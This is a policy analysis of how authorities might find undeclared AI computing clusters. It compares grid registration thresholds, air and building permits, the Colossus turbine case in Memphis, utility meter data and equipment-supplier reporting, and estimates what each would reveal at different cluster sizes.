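| Rule | Who it covers |
|---|---|
| NERC registration, April draft | Sites of 20 MW or more, at 60 kV, with over 1 MW of computing equipment |
| NERC registration, August draft | Sites of 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or above |
| PJM draft rule on staying connected during faults | Computational loads totalling 50 MW or more, at 100 kV or above |
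| PJM registry, November proposal | Any customer of 50 MW or more at one location |
| MISO proposal | Large loads above 50 MW; "computational" if at least 25 MW of that is computing equipment |

The third row comes from PJM's *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026). The last row comes from Howland's *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (2026). MISO operates the grid in much of the central United States.

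Scher and Thiergart's figure for a 100,000-chip cluster implies 1.3 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 50 MW would run about 38,000 H100s, and the April threshold of 20 MW would have run about 15,000. The registry could therefore help enforce the higher of the two proposed bans described earlier, at roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, but would miss many clusters that break the lower one, at roughly 5,000. The voltage condition might also exclude a site that draws more than 50 MW in total through several lower-voltage lines.

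PJM already has a different kind of register. Since 12 October 2026, utilities have had to report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site, whether data centers or factories, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC approved the register but rejected rules that would have required large new customers to bring extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency.

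FERC still has to approve NERC's standards before anyone can enforce them. Another law firm, Snell & Wilmer, stresses in *FERC moves to bring data centers and other computational loads* that the July order doesn't itself bind every data center or developer. For finding clusters, the most important open question is how the rules will affect rented buildings. A landlord could register as both owner and operator, leaving the AI company that fills the halls with chips unnamed.

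The information that utilities collect might help more than the register. In an industry alert, NERC (2026) called for immediate action on how grid companies model and monitor computational loads, such as AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data center work. According to the unsigned Compute Law Blog, utilities are to request details from each owner, including the share of power that goes to computing, how fast demand rises and falls, any on-site generation, and what the facility is for. An authority with access to truthful answers would have much of what it needs, but an owner with something to hide could call the site a cryptocurrency mine.

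Grid faults might expose some of those false answers. If a customer claims to run a smelter but drops off the grid during every small voltage dip, like the data centers nearby, an engineer has reason to doubt the claim. I don't know of anyone who has tried this to find clusters. It wouldn't distinguish AI from cryptocurrency mining, because mines drop off too. PJM's draft rule would also gradually remove the clue by requiring data centers to stay connected during dips.

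### Building and air permits

A building permit usually gives an address, an owner, a contractor, a floor area and an estimated cost. Drawings filed with it may show electrical rooms and cooling plant. In the United States, cities and counties issue these permits, and each decides within state law what to publish. As a result, some construction information never becomes public, 404 Media found. The owner named on the permit, like the applicant for a grid connection, may be a company that exists only to hold the site.

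Air permits are often more useful because the application normally gives the number of engines or turbines and the model, fuel and rating of each, which lets an analyst estimate how much power the site needs. Even a site that takes all its power from the grid may need a permit for its backup generators. For example, a permit for 40 generators of 2.5 MW each covers 100 MW, and if a quarter of them are spares, the site probably needs about 75 MW. Epoch AI used gas turbine permits in this way, alongside land use maps and images of cooling equipment, to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio.

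Access to permits varies. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, publishes a list of the air permits it has issued to them. Other agencies release the documents only on request, and some exempt small or temporary engines. Outside the United States there may be no documents available, as with the Huawei site at Horinger. The Federation of American Scientists concludes from its case studies that nobody can rely exclusively on permits, official timelines or company statements.

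### The turbines at Colossus

Air permit records miss turbines that a company installs without a permit. The best-known case is Colossus, an AI cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI announced in June 2024 for a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid couldn't supply enough power right away, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit, told the county health department, which issues air permits in Memphis, that at least 18 turbines were on the site without permits.

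In January 2025 an xAI affiliate called CTC Property LLC applied for a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW. That March the law center arranged a flight over the site, and its photographs showed 35 turbines with a capacity of about 420 MW. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were on and that xAI was storing the rest. The law center then published thermal images that showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat.

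The county's view was that temporary turbines could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In July 2025 it approved the 15 turbines in the application. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had already given notice that it intended to sue xAI under the US Clean Air Act.

For its second Memphis cluster, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI, in notes quoted by 404 Media, called this an unusual choice, possibly made to get faster approval. Mississippi's regulators also treated trailer-mounted turbines as exempt from permitting for a year. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule rejecting the idea that such portable turbines are exempt. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and in April the NAACP sued xAI in federal court for running 27 without a permit.

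In Memphis, aerial photographs showed that xAI's site had about 170 MW more turbine capacity than the permit file listed, and thermal images showed that the turbines were running. On paper, that extra capacity would run some 130,000 H100s, though the true difference in computing was probably smaller because operators keep spare turbines. The grid records would also have understated the site's power, as they showed only what xAI planned to draw from the grid.

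A supplier report could have exposed the turbines sooner, depending on which supplier had to file. xAI rented many of its turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Texas company that owns mobile generators. A report from the manufacturer would have named the rental company as the buyer, perhaps before anyone had chosen Memphis. If rental companies also had to report each delivery, the authority could have had the address and the number of turbines in the summer of 2024, before the law center's first letter and well before its flight, but it would not have known which turbines were running.

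However, the authority would have gained less than that lead suggests, because Colossus's location was public from the start and the missing information was an accurate count. A hidden cluster would also be harder to find with the law center's method, since somebody has to know where to send the plane.

Gas supply can also reveal a site that generates its own power. At an assumed efficiency of 35%, turbines producing 420 MW burn about 95 million cubic feet of natural gas a day. Only a pipeline can practically deliver that much, so a gas utility or pipeline company knows the site's address and roughly how much power it can generate. Gas connections rarely appear in lists of sources for finding clusters, but for a site like Colossus they could replace much of the missing grid record.

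### How much power will come from on-site generation?

Colossus was early, but many developers have since made similar plans, mostly because they can install turbines or gas engines faster than a utility can build a line. In February 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 American data centers with plans for their own power supply. Their combined capacity would be 56 GW, about 30% of all the data center capacity planned in the country. Most of the 56 GW did not yet exist, and some of it will never be built.

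Most of these sites will probably leave some trace in grid records, because many developers want a utility connection later or as a backup. But their requests would cover only the power they want from the grid. In its June orders, FERC told grid operators to write clearer rules for customers with generation behind the meter, which may improve those records. NERC's registration wouldn't help with a site that has no grid connection, since its criteria depend on the connection's size and voltage.

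Air permits should cover these sites, because turbines that run all year are major sources of pollution. They did not at Colossus because regulators accepted an exemption for temporary turbines. Ending that exemption, or extending the rules that require power plants to register their generators, would improve the existing records without involving equipment makers.

### What utilities achieve against people who hide

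Cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a test of utility records against people trying to hide their electricity use. A mine is a building full of specialised computers that run day and night, and some miners steal electricity by wiring around the meter. In November 2025 Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that Tenaga Nasional, the national power company, had found 13,827 premises mining with stolen electricity between 2020 and August 2025. The company put its losses at 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

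A bypassed meter makes the customer's own record useless, so the company has to look one step further up the line. It measures the electricity that leaves a local substation and subtracts what the customers' meters record:

unexplained loss = electricity sent out − electricity metered − normal losses in the wires

Suppose a substation sends out 5 MW, the customers' meters add up to 4.2 MW, and the wires normally lose 0.2 MW. Someone on that part of the network is taking about 0.6 MW without paying. The calculation doesn't identify the building, so investigators still have to search the area. Tenaga Nasional has been installing smart meters at its substations to detect this kind of theft and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises. Police have also flown drones with thermal cameras.

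The sites it found were small. Losses averaged about 333,000 ringgit at each of the 13,827 premises. Assuming electricity cost 0.5 ringgit per kilowatt-hour and each mine ran for a year, the average mine drew about 76 kilowatts, enough for about 60 H100s. That is far below the 10 MW at which Clymer's image classifier started to miss data centers. A utility with good meters can evidently find very small computing sites, although nobody knows how many mines Malaysia has missed.

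Malaysia's method would have a harder time finding an undeclared AI cluster, because it detects electricity theft. It finds cryptocurrency miners who steal power, but a company hiding 5,000 H100s could afford its electricity bill and would have good reason to pay it and not tamper with its meter. The utility would then have an accurate record of a customer using about 6.5 MW, listed under whatever business the customer said it ran. Stealing the power would make a large cluster easier to find, because several megawatts of unexplained loss would stand out on a local network.

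### Other customers with the same load

If a customer pays for its electricity, the utility's best clue is the pattern of use. An AI cluster runs at night and at weekends, when an office or a shop uses much less. Many other customers also run at those times, and cryptocurrency mines alone are a large group. The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, had maximum power figures for 101 of the 137 American mines mentioned earlier. Together, those 101 could draw 10,275 MW, about two-thirds of the IT power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database.

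If the country had 5 undeclared clusters whose records looked just like those of the 137 mines, an inspector who picked one of the 142 sites at random would have a 3.5% chance of finding a cluster. That is below the 5% needed to justify an inspection at the invented prices used earlier. Including smelters and other steady industrial users would lower the chance further. Some differences would help inspectors tell clusters from mines. Many Texas mines shut down when electricity is expensive, which an AI company is less likely to do because its chips cost far more than mining machines. Large training runs can also make a site's demand swing sharply within seconds, though an ordinary billing meter is too slow to record this.

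Better records of new requests would still miss some cryptocurrency mines that convert to AI computing. Several American mining companies have already converted sites. A mine already has a substation, a grid connection and a building with cooling, so if the new chips draw no more power than the old machines, the owner doesn't need to ask the utility for anything. PJM's proposed registry would record each large customer's current service as a baseline and study only new or increased requests, so a 100 MW mine that became a 100 MW AI cluster would look unchanged unless the utility asked again what the site was for. The conversion would probably require new cooling equipment and electrical gear inside the building, because AI servers use more power per rack than mining machines do.

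## What would reports from equipment suppliers add?

Firms that sell new cooling and electrical equipment to a cryptocurrency mine may be among the few outsiders who know it is becoming an AI cluster. But most large clusters are built on empty land, and the utility, the permit office and satellite companies have all had a chance to notice them before the equipment arrives. How much supplier reports could add depends on what a site buys, when its owner orders it, and who else buys the same equipment.

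### What a site has to buy

An illustrative site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 draws 140 MW in total. Makers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which also count current that does no useful work. If 95% of the load is useful power, a reasonable assumption for a data center, the site needs about 147 MVA of transformer capacity. Two 80 MVA transformers can carry that, and a cautious owner would buy a third so that one breakdown doesn't stop the computers.

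A site that makes its own power could run on three 50 MW gas turbines, with a fourth as a spare. Turbines of about that size are on the market. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) includes a photograph of a 52 MW plant in South Carolina that uses one from GE Vernova, an American maker of power equipment. The owner could also install 12 smaller turbines, plus spares, if each produced 12 MW, the average for the 35 turbines in Memphis.

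The cooling plant contains far more units. To remove 110 MW of heat, the site would need 55 chillers of 2 MW each. Cooling towers as large as those at Google's Omaha site handle about 30 MW each, so four would be enough.

The table repeats the calculations for a site a tenth of the size. Apart from the 50 MW turbine, the ratings are round-number assumptions. The last three rows leave out spares.

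| | 100 MW of IT power | 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 140 MW | 14 MW |
| Main transformers, including a spare | 3 of 80 MVA | 2 of 20 MVA, or none |
| Turbines, including a spare, if the site makes its own power | 4 of 50 MW | 2 of 16 MW |
| Smaller transformers of 2.5 MVA | 59 | 6 |
| Backup diesel generators of 2.5 MW | 56 | 6 |
| Air-cooled chillers of 2 MW | 55 | 6 |

The smaller site's orders are much harder to recognise. It may take power at the lower voltage that serves local businesses, and would then need no large transformer. A hospital or a factory might easily order six chillers or six diesel generators. Koopmanschap and Barten's clue for a cluster of this size was a cooling plant too big for its building, but a chiller order doesn't include the building's floor area.

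The buyer may also go through a dealer and never deal with the maker. A dealer who sells from stock has little reason to ask what the equipment is for. Power Magazine reports that the small transformers used in local distribution have become easier to get, while large ones still take more than two years.

An owner could exploit this by splitting a 100 MW cluster into ten sites of 10 MW, though the network would be slower. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to rule out large, decentralised collections of AI chips as well as hidden data centers, but equipment suppliers could do little to help verifiers find the decentralised collections.

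### Earlier warning

Owners often have to order large electrical equipment before they clear the land, because it takes so long to make. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, found that waits in mid-2025 averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect generators to the grid, according to Power Magazine. By early 2026 the wait for step-up transformers had passed 160 weeks, ColoradoBiz reports, and high-voltage circuit breakers took 125 weeks, up from 77 in 2023. The largest transformers can take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

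Estimated waits for turbines vary more. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives a wait of about three years at Siemens Energy, a German maker. But Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026) reports that in April a Siemens Energy sales executive had described filling orders for 2030 and 2031. An executive at Mitsubishi Power, the third big maker, put delivery times at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

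To see how much warning an order gives, compare these waits with the first sign that a satellite can see:

warning gained = lead time + installation time − construction time

Equipment orders would give earlier warning than satellite images when the equipment takes longer to deliver, install and test than the site takes to build. Huawei's Building 1 at Horinger took about 20 months from the first land clearing to the day it was ready. If a similar site needed three months to install and test its equipment, and its transformers took 128 weeks (29 months) to arrive, the owner would have to order them 12 months before clearing the land. If turbines took five years to arrive, the owner would have to order them 43 months before clearing. For a chiller with an assumed wait of eight months, the owner could order nine months after clearing, so satellite images would show the cleared land first.

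The formula is misleading for the fastest builders. For a site that goes from bare land to working computers in 12 months, it gives 20 months' warning from the transformers. But a developer who chose the land first couldn't have waited 29 months for a transformer and still finished in 12. The equipment must have come from a factory slot reserved before the developer chose a site, from another project, from a reseller or from a rental fleet. xAI, for example, had turbines in Memphis about two months after announcing its cluster there. The first document that ties a machine to an address is then the resale, rental or delivery record, which may come only weeks before the machine starts.

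Advance reservations are common. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* says that developers and utilities have to secure production slots further and further ahead. In July 2026 GE Vernova told investors that it had 116 GW of gas equipment under contract, with 53 GW in firm orders and 63 GW in slot reservations (GE Vernova 2026). *GE Vernova vs Siemens Energy vs Hitachi Energy* (Fazal 2026) cautions that a reservation secures a place in the production schedule but isn't equivalent to an order. A report of a reservation might give an authority a customer's name and a delivery year but no site.

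Equipment ordered for a specific address may still end up somewhere else. According to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Tom's Hardware, developers were likely to delay or cancel close to half of the American data centers planned for 2026, partly because they couldn't get electrical equipment. An owner who cancels a project can sell its transformers or use them at another site.

A data center building is sometimes finished before its equipment arrives. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Kyri Baker, 2026) describes two new data centers in Silicon Valley that couldn't start operating because the equipment to power them wasn't available. An analyst with satellite images could have found both before any supplier reported a delivery.

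For a site on the public grid, the utility usually has the same early warning, so the 12 months' notice in the Horinger example would be new mainly to an authority that can't read the utility's files.

### Turbines outside the grid queue

A site that makes all its own power may have no utility file, but its owner still has to buy equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) examines the electrical equipment that AI data centers need and how easily shortages could delay it. The researchers listed 220 components, 113 on the public grid's side of the meter and 107 on the site's side. They scored the critical ones on measures such as supplier concentration and trade volatility.

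According to a brief on the same research, RAND found that off-grid sites, and sites that use temporary power while they wait for a grid connection, still need many of the same components as grid-connected sites, especially for generation. It also found that generation equipment generally comes from more concentrated markets than transmission equipment.

RAND was studying shortages, but the finding also matters for detection. An owner who generates power on site to avoid the utility has to buy from a market with fewer sellers, so an authority would have fewer firms to ask. The evidence is less direct for temporary power equipment, because RAND did not list it separately.

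There are also few enough turbines to check one by one. GE Vernova shipped 29 in the second quarter of 2026 and took orders for 113 more, including 61 aeroderivatives, which are turbines adapted from jet engines. Tom's Hardware reports that developers order aeroderivatives in bulk, mounted on trailers, to power AI clusters until a grid connection is ready.

Air permits normally list the same turbines that a supplier would report, so supplier reports would add information mainly when the owner has skipped the permit, as xAI did in Memphis, or when a regulator has exempted the machines. An owner can also avoid turbine makers by using gas engines or fuel cells.

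### Rated capacity

An equipment order gives the exact rating of each machine, while an estimate from satellite images can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. But the total rating of the machines can exceed the power the site uses, because some may be spares. A site that orders three 80 MVA transformers can draw up to about 152 MW if one is a spare, or 228 MW, 1.5 times as much, if the owner plans to use all three. Similarly, four 50 MW turbines could mean a 140 MW site with a spare or a 200 MW site without one. For most large sites, a grid request or an air permit already gives figures that are just as good.

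Cooling orders might improve estimates more, because they would show which type of machine the analysts were looking at. For example, a sales record would have prevented the mistake over the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site. Some uncertainty would remain, because a unit's real capacity also depends on how the operator runs it, as Epoch AI notes.

Better numbers would matter most for a site close to a reporting threshold. But if the threshold is 10 MW, such a site buys ordinary equipment, and its supplier may never file a report.

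### The name on the invoice

As with grid requests, the customer named on an invoice may not be the company that will use the chips, and a transformer supplier has no commercial need to find out which company will.

GE Vernova's contract with SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, shows how much an equipment maker can know. In late 2026 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the contract was for slightly less than 8 GW at a single site in Ohio and named Kiewit as the engineering and construction contractor, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, a machine-written news alert. An authority would learn the customer, the contractor and the state from this, but not who will use the electricity.

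Suppliers may know more than permit offices about who is paying. Anyone can set up a company to sign a building application, but turbine makers want large payments years before delivery. GE Vernova had already collected more than half the value of the SoftBank contract, although it doesn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029. Turbines cost roughly $3,000 per kilowatt on average, according to research by EPRI, an electricity research institute, cited in Utility Dive. At that price, the four turbines for the 100 MW site would cost about $600 million. A shell company can't pay a deposit on that sum without a wealthy backer, so a supplier report would be more useful if it named the payer and any guarantor as well as the buyer.

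Utilities will have similar information about grid-connected sites if the upfront deposits that American grid operators have proposed take effect. Suppliers would be most useful here for sites that generate their own power and so pay no utility deposit.

### Countries that publish no permits

At Horinger, a supplier report might have given an earlier date and a better power figure than the satellite images did. A report would be worth much more for an unannounced site in a country whose records the authority can't read, provided the equipment came from abroad. GE Vernova has gas equipment contracts with about 100 customers in 26 countries, so a reporting rule in the few countries that export turbines would also cover buyers in many others. The rule would not cover equipment that a country makes for itself.

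Customs records already contain some of this information. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that the United States imported $77.1 billion worth of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries in 2025, up from $33.2 billion in 2020. But some customs codes are too broad to identify the goods. RAND found that the codes for power lines and cables also cover related products, and it recommends more detailed trade data for components such as turbines and transformers. With better codes, an authority could learn that a country had imported twelve 80 MVA transformers in a year, but not where in the country they went.

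A US reporting rule would have to cover importers as well as domestic factories, or it would miss most power transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up 80% of the US supply in 2025.

### Which equipment is worth tracking?

Utilities, factories and hospitals buy all of this equipment too. About 80% of GE Vernova's gas capacity under contract is for what it calls traditional customers, and 20% is for data centers. But Argus reports that data center developers account for most of the demand at Siemens Energy. The shares may differ because GE Vernova was describing its worldwide contracts, while the Siemens Energy account came from a sales executive speaking at an American industry meeting.

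Data centers accounted for $2.7 billion, or 43%, of GE Vernova's $6.3 billion in orders for grid equipment, including transformers and switchgear, in the second quarter of 2026. ColoradoBiz reports a Wood Mackenzie estimate that data centers bought just under 2% of US electrical equipment in 2020 and could buy as much as 40% in its accelerated scenarios. Marshall (2026) reports in *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* that their spending could rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030.

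This growth won't make undeclared clusters much easier to find. A larger share of transformer orders will be for data centers, but the authority will already know about nearly all of those data centers.

The ranking below starts with the types of equipment that are most useful to track. It is partly a judgement, because nobody publishes comparable figures for every type.

| Equipment | Makers | Can an authority trace a unit to a site? | Data centers' share of purchases |
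|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Three dominate the American market | Usually, except for rented and resold units | 20% of GE Vernova's contracted capacity; apparently higher at Siemens Energy |
| Large transformers | More makers, many of them abroad | Usually, because makers build each to order | No separate figure; included in GE Vernova's 43% |
| Switchgear | Many for ordinary units, fewer for high voltage | Sometimes | No separate figure; included in GE Vernova's 43% |
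| Backup generators | A handful for the largest units, which dealers often sell | Sometimes, but air permits often list them | No figure found |
| Cooling plant | Many | Rarely for standard chillers | No figure found |

Turbines come first partly because few companies sell them. Electrical Contractor names GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as the three dominant companies in the American market. Other firms make some of the smaller turbines that can run a data center, so an authority would need a longer list.

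Makers also stay involved with turbines after selling them. GE Vernova sells long-term service agreements, and it told investors that its largest model had passed four million operating hours, which suggests that it tracks how much those machines run. A rental company with similar records could have settled the argument in Memphis over how many of xAI's turbines were running.

A large transformer is easy to trace because its maker designs it for a particular voltage and capacity, and because it is so heavy that moving it takes special transport. The owner can resell it, but the buyer needs a site with matching connections.

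Suppliers ship many more units of switchgear than turbines. GE Vernova alone shipped about 9,000 units of one type, air-insulated switchgear, in 2025 and planned to ship about 10,500 in 2026. Matching each unit to a building would take far more work than matching a few hundred turbines, and each match would reveal less about the site's total power.

Some of these markets are becoming more concentrated. GE Vernova bought full ownership of the transformer maker Prolec in early 2026, and in October it agreed to buy Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment, for $9 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger*. After each merger, an authority has one fewer company to ask about the same number of orders.

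### What suppliers already tell investors

Equipment makers publish a lot about their sales to data centers because investors want to know how much the companies are benefiting from the AI boom. In 2025 Siemens Energy reported 8 GW of planned turbines for American data centers, with 2 GW booked and 6 GW reserved, according to S&P Global. Siemens' *Press Call Q1 FY2026* attributes record orders in its building and power equipment business to major data center contracts, mainly in the United States. According to Penrod (2026), *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, the American electrical equipment maker Hubbell reported in October 2026 that its sales to data centers had risen by more than 80%.

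These published totals are too coarse for an authority to find undeclared clusters by checking whether makers have sold more turbines for data centers than the sites it knows about would need. GE Vernova gave data centers' share of its 116 GW as approximately 20%, or about 23 GW. A 1% error in the 23 GW would be 230 MW, more than the 140 MW site in the example. If the true share were 19%, the difference would be 1.2 GW, or about eight such sites.

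The totals also mix machines for delivery this year with reservations for 2031, but they could still help with planning. An energy regulator that sees reservations for data centers rising much faster than grid requests has reason to expect more on-site generation and can prepare to check more air permits.

To find one site, an authority would need order details that makers don't usually publish, including the customer, rating, delivery date and address for each machine. Strazik discussed SoftBank's contract but declined to comment on its arrangements with other equipment manufacturers. A supplier can describe only its own sales, so an authority would have to combine reports from several firms to list all the equipment at a site.

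### The orders worth reporting

An authority would get the most from supplier reports by matching them with the records it already has. Suppose suppliers report 400 turbine deliveries in a country in one year, each to a different site. The authority matches 360 of them to known power plants, factories and declared data centers. Of the remaining 40, one is at an undeclared cluster and the other 39 are at places such as oil fields, where the paperwork is missing or late.

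Each unmatched delivery then has a 2.5% chance of leading to the cluster, still below the 5% that justified an inspection at the invented prices used earlier. If satellite images again confirm nine in ten true sites and wrongly confirm one in ten others, the authority can expect to be left with 0.9 true sites and 3.9 false ones. Each remaining site then has about a 19% chance of being the cluster, enough to justify an inspection. Unlike a general rule for spotting suspicious orders, this method removes sites that the existing sources have already found, so every true site left is new.

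Supplier reports would work only if they covered deliveries as well as orders. An order may be years old and have no address, while a delivery has a destination. Rental companies and resellers would have to report too.

Large transformers would be worth reporting when the authority can't see utility records, particularly if the transformers cross a border. When it can see those records, a transformer report mostly repeats the grid request. It adds information when the transformer goes to an address with no request on file, or with a request much smaller than the transformer's rating.

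Neither kind of report would catch most conversions of cryptocurrency mines to AI computing, but reports of liquid cooling orders might, because the new servers may need coolant piped directly to the racks. The pumps and heat exchangers that supply the coolant sit indoors, where satellites can't see them, and a hospital or supermarket would have no use for them. Some supercomputers and cryptocurrency mines also use liquid cooling, so an order wouldn't prove that the owner had installed AI chips.

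The authority could find some conversions of cryptocurrency mines to AI clusters without supplier reports, by photographing each of the 137 known American mines every few months and looking for new chillers or construction. Reports on liquid-cooling equipment would add conversions that leave the outside of the building unchanged and conversions at mines missing from the list.

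## Would supplier reports expose a company hiding a cluster at home?

A government is in a strong position to find an undeclared cluster in its own country. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, anyone can use satellites, but photographing sites from aircraft requires access to the airspace, and monitoring power use requires the utilities' cooperation. A government can usually get both at home, and it can also order a company to hand over documents. How much supplier reports could add to these methods depends on how the company breaks the rule.

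The examples below use sites with 100, 10 and 1 MW of IT power because some of the draft rules would cover clusters well below 10 MW.

### Companies that build openly

A company might build an ordinary data center and never declare it. The utility would be the first to know about a 100 MW cluster, because the company would have to request about 140 MW. The authority can compare the utility's largest customers with the list of declared clusters and write to any company that is missing. Equipment reports would mostly repeat the utility's information, unless the site generates its own power without an air permit, as xAI's did in Memphis.

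A 10 MW site draws about 14 MW in total, which is too little to appear in the registers that NERC and PJM are planning. Its owner would still be a large customer of a local utility, and equipment suppliers would know little that the utility doesn't.

With the same round-number ratings as before, a 1 MW site needs only one 2.5 MVA transformer, one 2.5 MW generator and one 2 MW chiller, plus any spares. A cold-storage warehouse could buy the same equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten can only estimate that between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide are this size or larger. A company that has a 1 MW cluster but isn't hiding it may not know about the law, and a letter to every data center operator would probably reach it sooner than an analyst reading chiller orders would.

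Other companies might declare the site but understate what is in it. If a company hides generating capacity, a report from the firm that sold or rented it the turbines would reveal this, and the authority could send an inspector to count them.

Power equipment orders don't reveal hidden chips. A company that replaced chips like those at Horinger with chips like those at Abilene could more than double its computing capacity at the same total power, without buying a transformer.

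Chip sales records are a much better check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing sales with an on-site count revealed the gap of about 50,000 chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips were diverted.

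### Staying below the threshold

Suppose owners must declare clusters of 10 MW or more, and a company says its site has 9.5 MW. Its cooling plant has to remove about 10.5 MW of heat, which takes six 2 MW chillers. Six chillers can also cool 10.9 MW of computers, so a supplier report wouldn't show whether the site is above the threshold. The electricity meter wouldn't either, because a peak reading of 13.3 MW could mean 9.5 MW of computers with a PUE of 1.4 or 11.1 MW with a PUE of 1.2. The authority would have to inspect the site and count the chips.

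A company could also spread 90 MW over ten sites of 9 MW. If different shell companies own the sites and different utilities serve them, each utility sees one unremarkable customer. But a manufacturer that sells one buyer 50 chillers for ten addresses sees the whole project. Supplier reports could therefore reveal a common owner that utility files don't, if they name whoever paid. The company could prevent this by ordering from several dealers. The reports would also reveal less about ten sites of 1 MW, which would use stock equipment.

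The authority's next step depends on how the law is drafted. If the threshold applies to each site, a company with ten sites of 9 MW has broken no rule, and the reports are useful only as evidence for changing the law. The authority can demand a declaration for the total if the threshold covers everything one company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods needing less communication between chips will make a given threshold harder to maintain, which gives drafters a reason to apply it to the company's total.

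### Front companies and diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. In the largest case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company didn't have the capacity to store or use that many servers.

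Epoch AI estimates the chips in the Supermicro case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would need a site of about 114 MW at Abilene's ratio of computing to power. An authority that looked for this buyer's transformers and chillers would have found none, but it could have learned the same by asking the utility whether the buyer had a connection of that size.

Most known cases are much smaller. Epoch AI's table of diversion has 12 entries, and only two exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one of the others, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips in this case and leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection apparently didn't stop the diversion. Nvidia still had a reason to check the order, but a transformer maker would have seen nothing unusual, because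 the chips would need only about 3 MW of power.

These chips went to China, where selling them isn't illegal. A front company breaking a reporting rule at home would need an inconspicuous place to run its chips, and an existing industrial building would suit it well. Suppose it leases a disused foundry with a 20 MW grid connection and installs 10 MW of AI servers. The site draws only 14 MW, so like a converted cryptocurrency mine, it needs no new grid request. In satellite images the only change might be six new chillers beside an old factory, and the site would look to neighbours like a business reopening.

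Indoors, the company would need smaller transformers, bus duct and perhaps an uninterruptible power supply for the whole 10 MW. A foundry has little use for one that large. If suppliers reported these deliveries, the authority could compare the address with the utility's file, ask for hourly meter readings, and send an inspector if the load stayed flat through nights and weekends. The company could lower the risk of being caught by buying used equipment, or by doing without the battery system and restarting its training runs after power cuts.

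Chip tracking would eventually make equipment reports less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new AI chip goes to a monitored facility, authorities only have to search for hidden clusters once, when the rules begin. The reports would then mostly help find chips sold before tracking started and chips that tracking missed.

### Which sizes would benefit

The table shows what supplier reports would add in each case. For split clusters, the sizes are totals over ten sites.

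| What the owner does | Who notices first | Added at 100 MW | Added at 10 MW | Added at 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds openly, doesn't declare | Utility | Turbine count, if there is no air permit | Same, at the few sites with turbines | Nothing |
| Declares, but understates power | Utility, or thermal images if the site makes its own power | Undeclared turbines | Undeclared turbines | Nothing |
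| Declares, but understates chips | Chip seller or inspector | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Splits the cluster over ten sites | Possibly nobody | A common payer, if the company buys direct | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uses a front company and diverted chips | Utility at 100 MW, chip seller below that | Little | Possibly a converted building or a site with its own turbines | Nothing |

The largest gain should therefore be at around 10 MW, though its size depends on the details. As an invented example, take 100 undeclared sites of each size. Suppose the existing sources miss 2 of the 100 MW sites, and supplier reports catch 1 of those. Suppose the existing sources miss 90 of the 1 MW sites, and reports catch 2. Finally, suppose the existing sources miss 30 of the 10 MW sites, half of them in converted buildings or running on their own power, and reports catch 9 of those 15. Supplier reports then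 raise total detection by 9 percentage points at 10 MW, but by only 1 point at 100 MW and 2 points at 1 MW.

But catching the 9 sites depends on a rule that covers dealers, resellers, and indoor electrical equipment as well as turbines. If the rule covered only makers of turbines and large transformers, reports might catch only the few sites with turbines, perhaps 2 of the 15. The gain at 10 MW would then be no larger than at 1 MW. A broad rule would also require reports on many more innocent orders.

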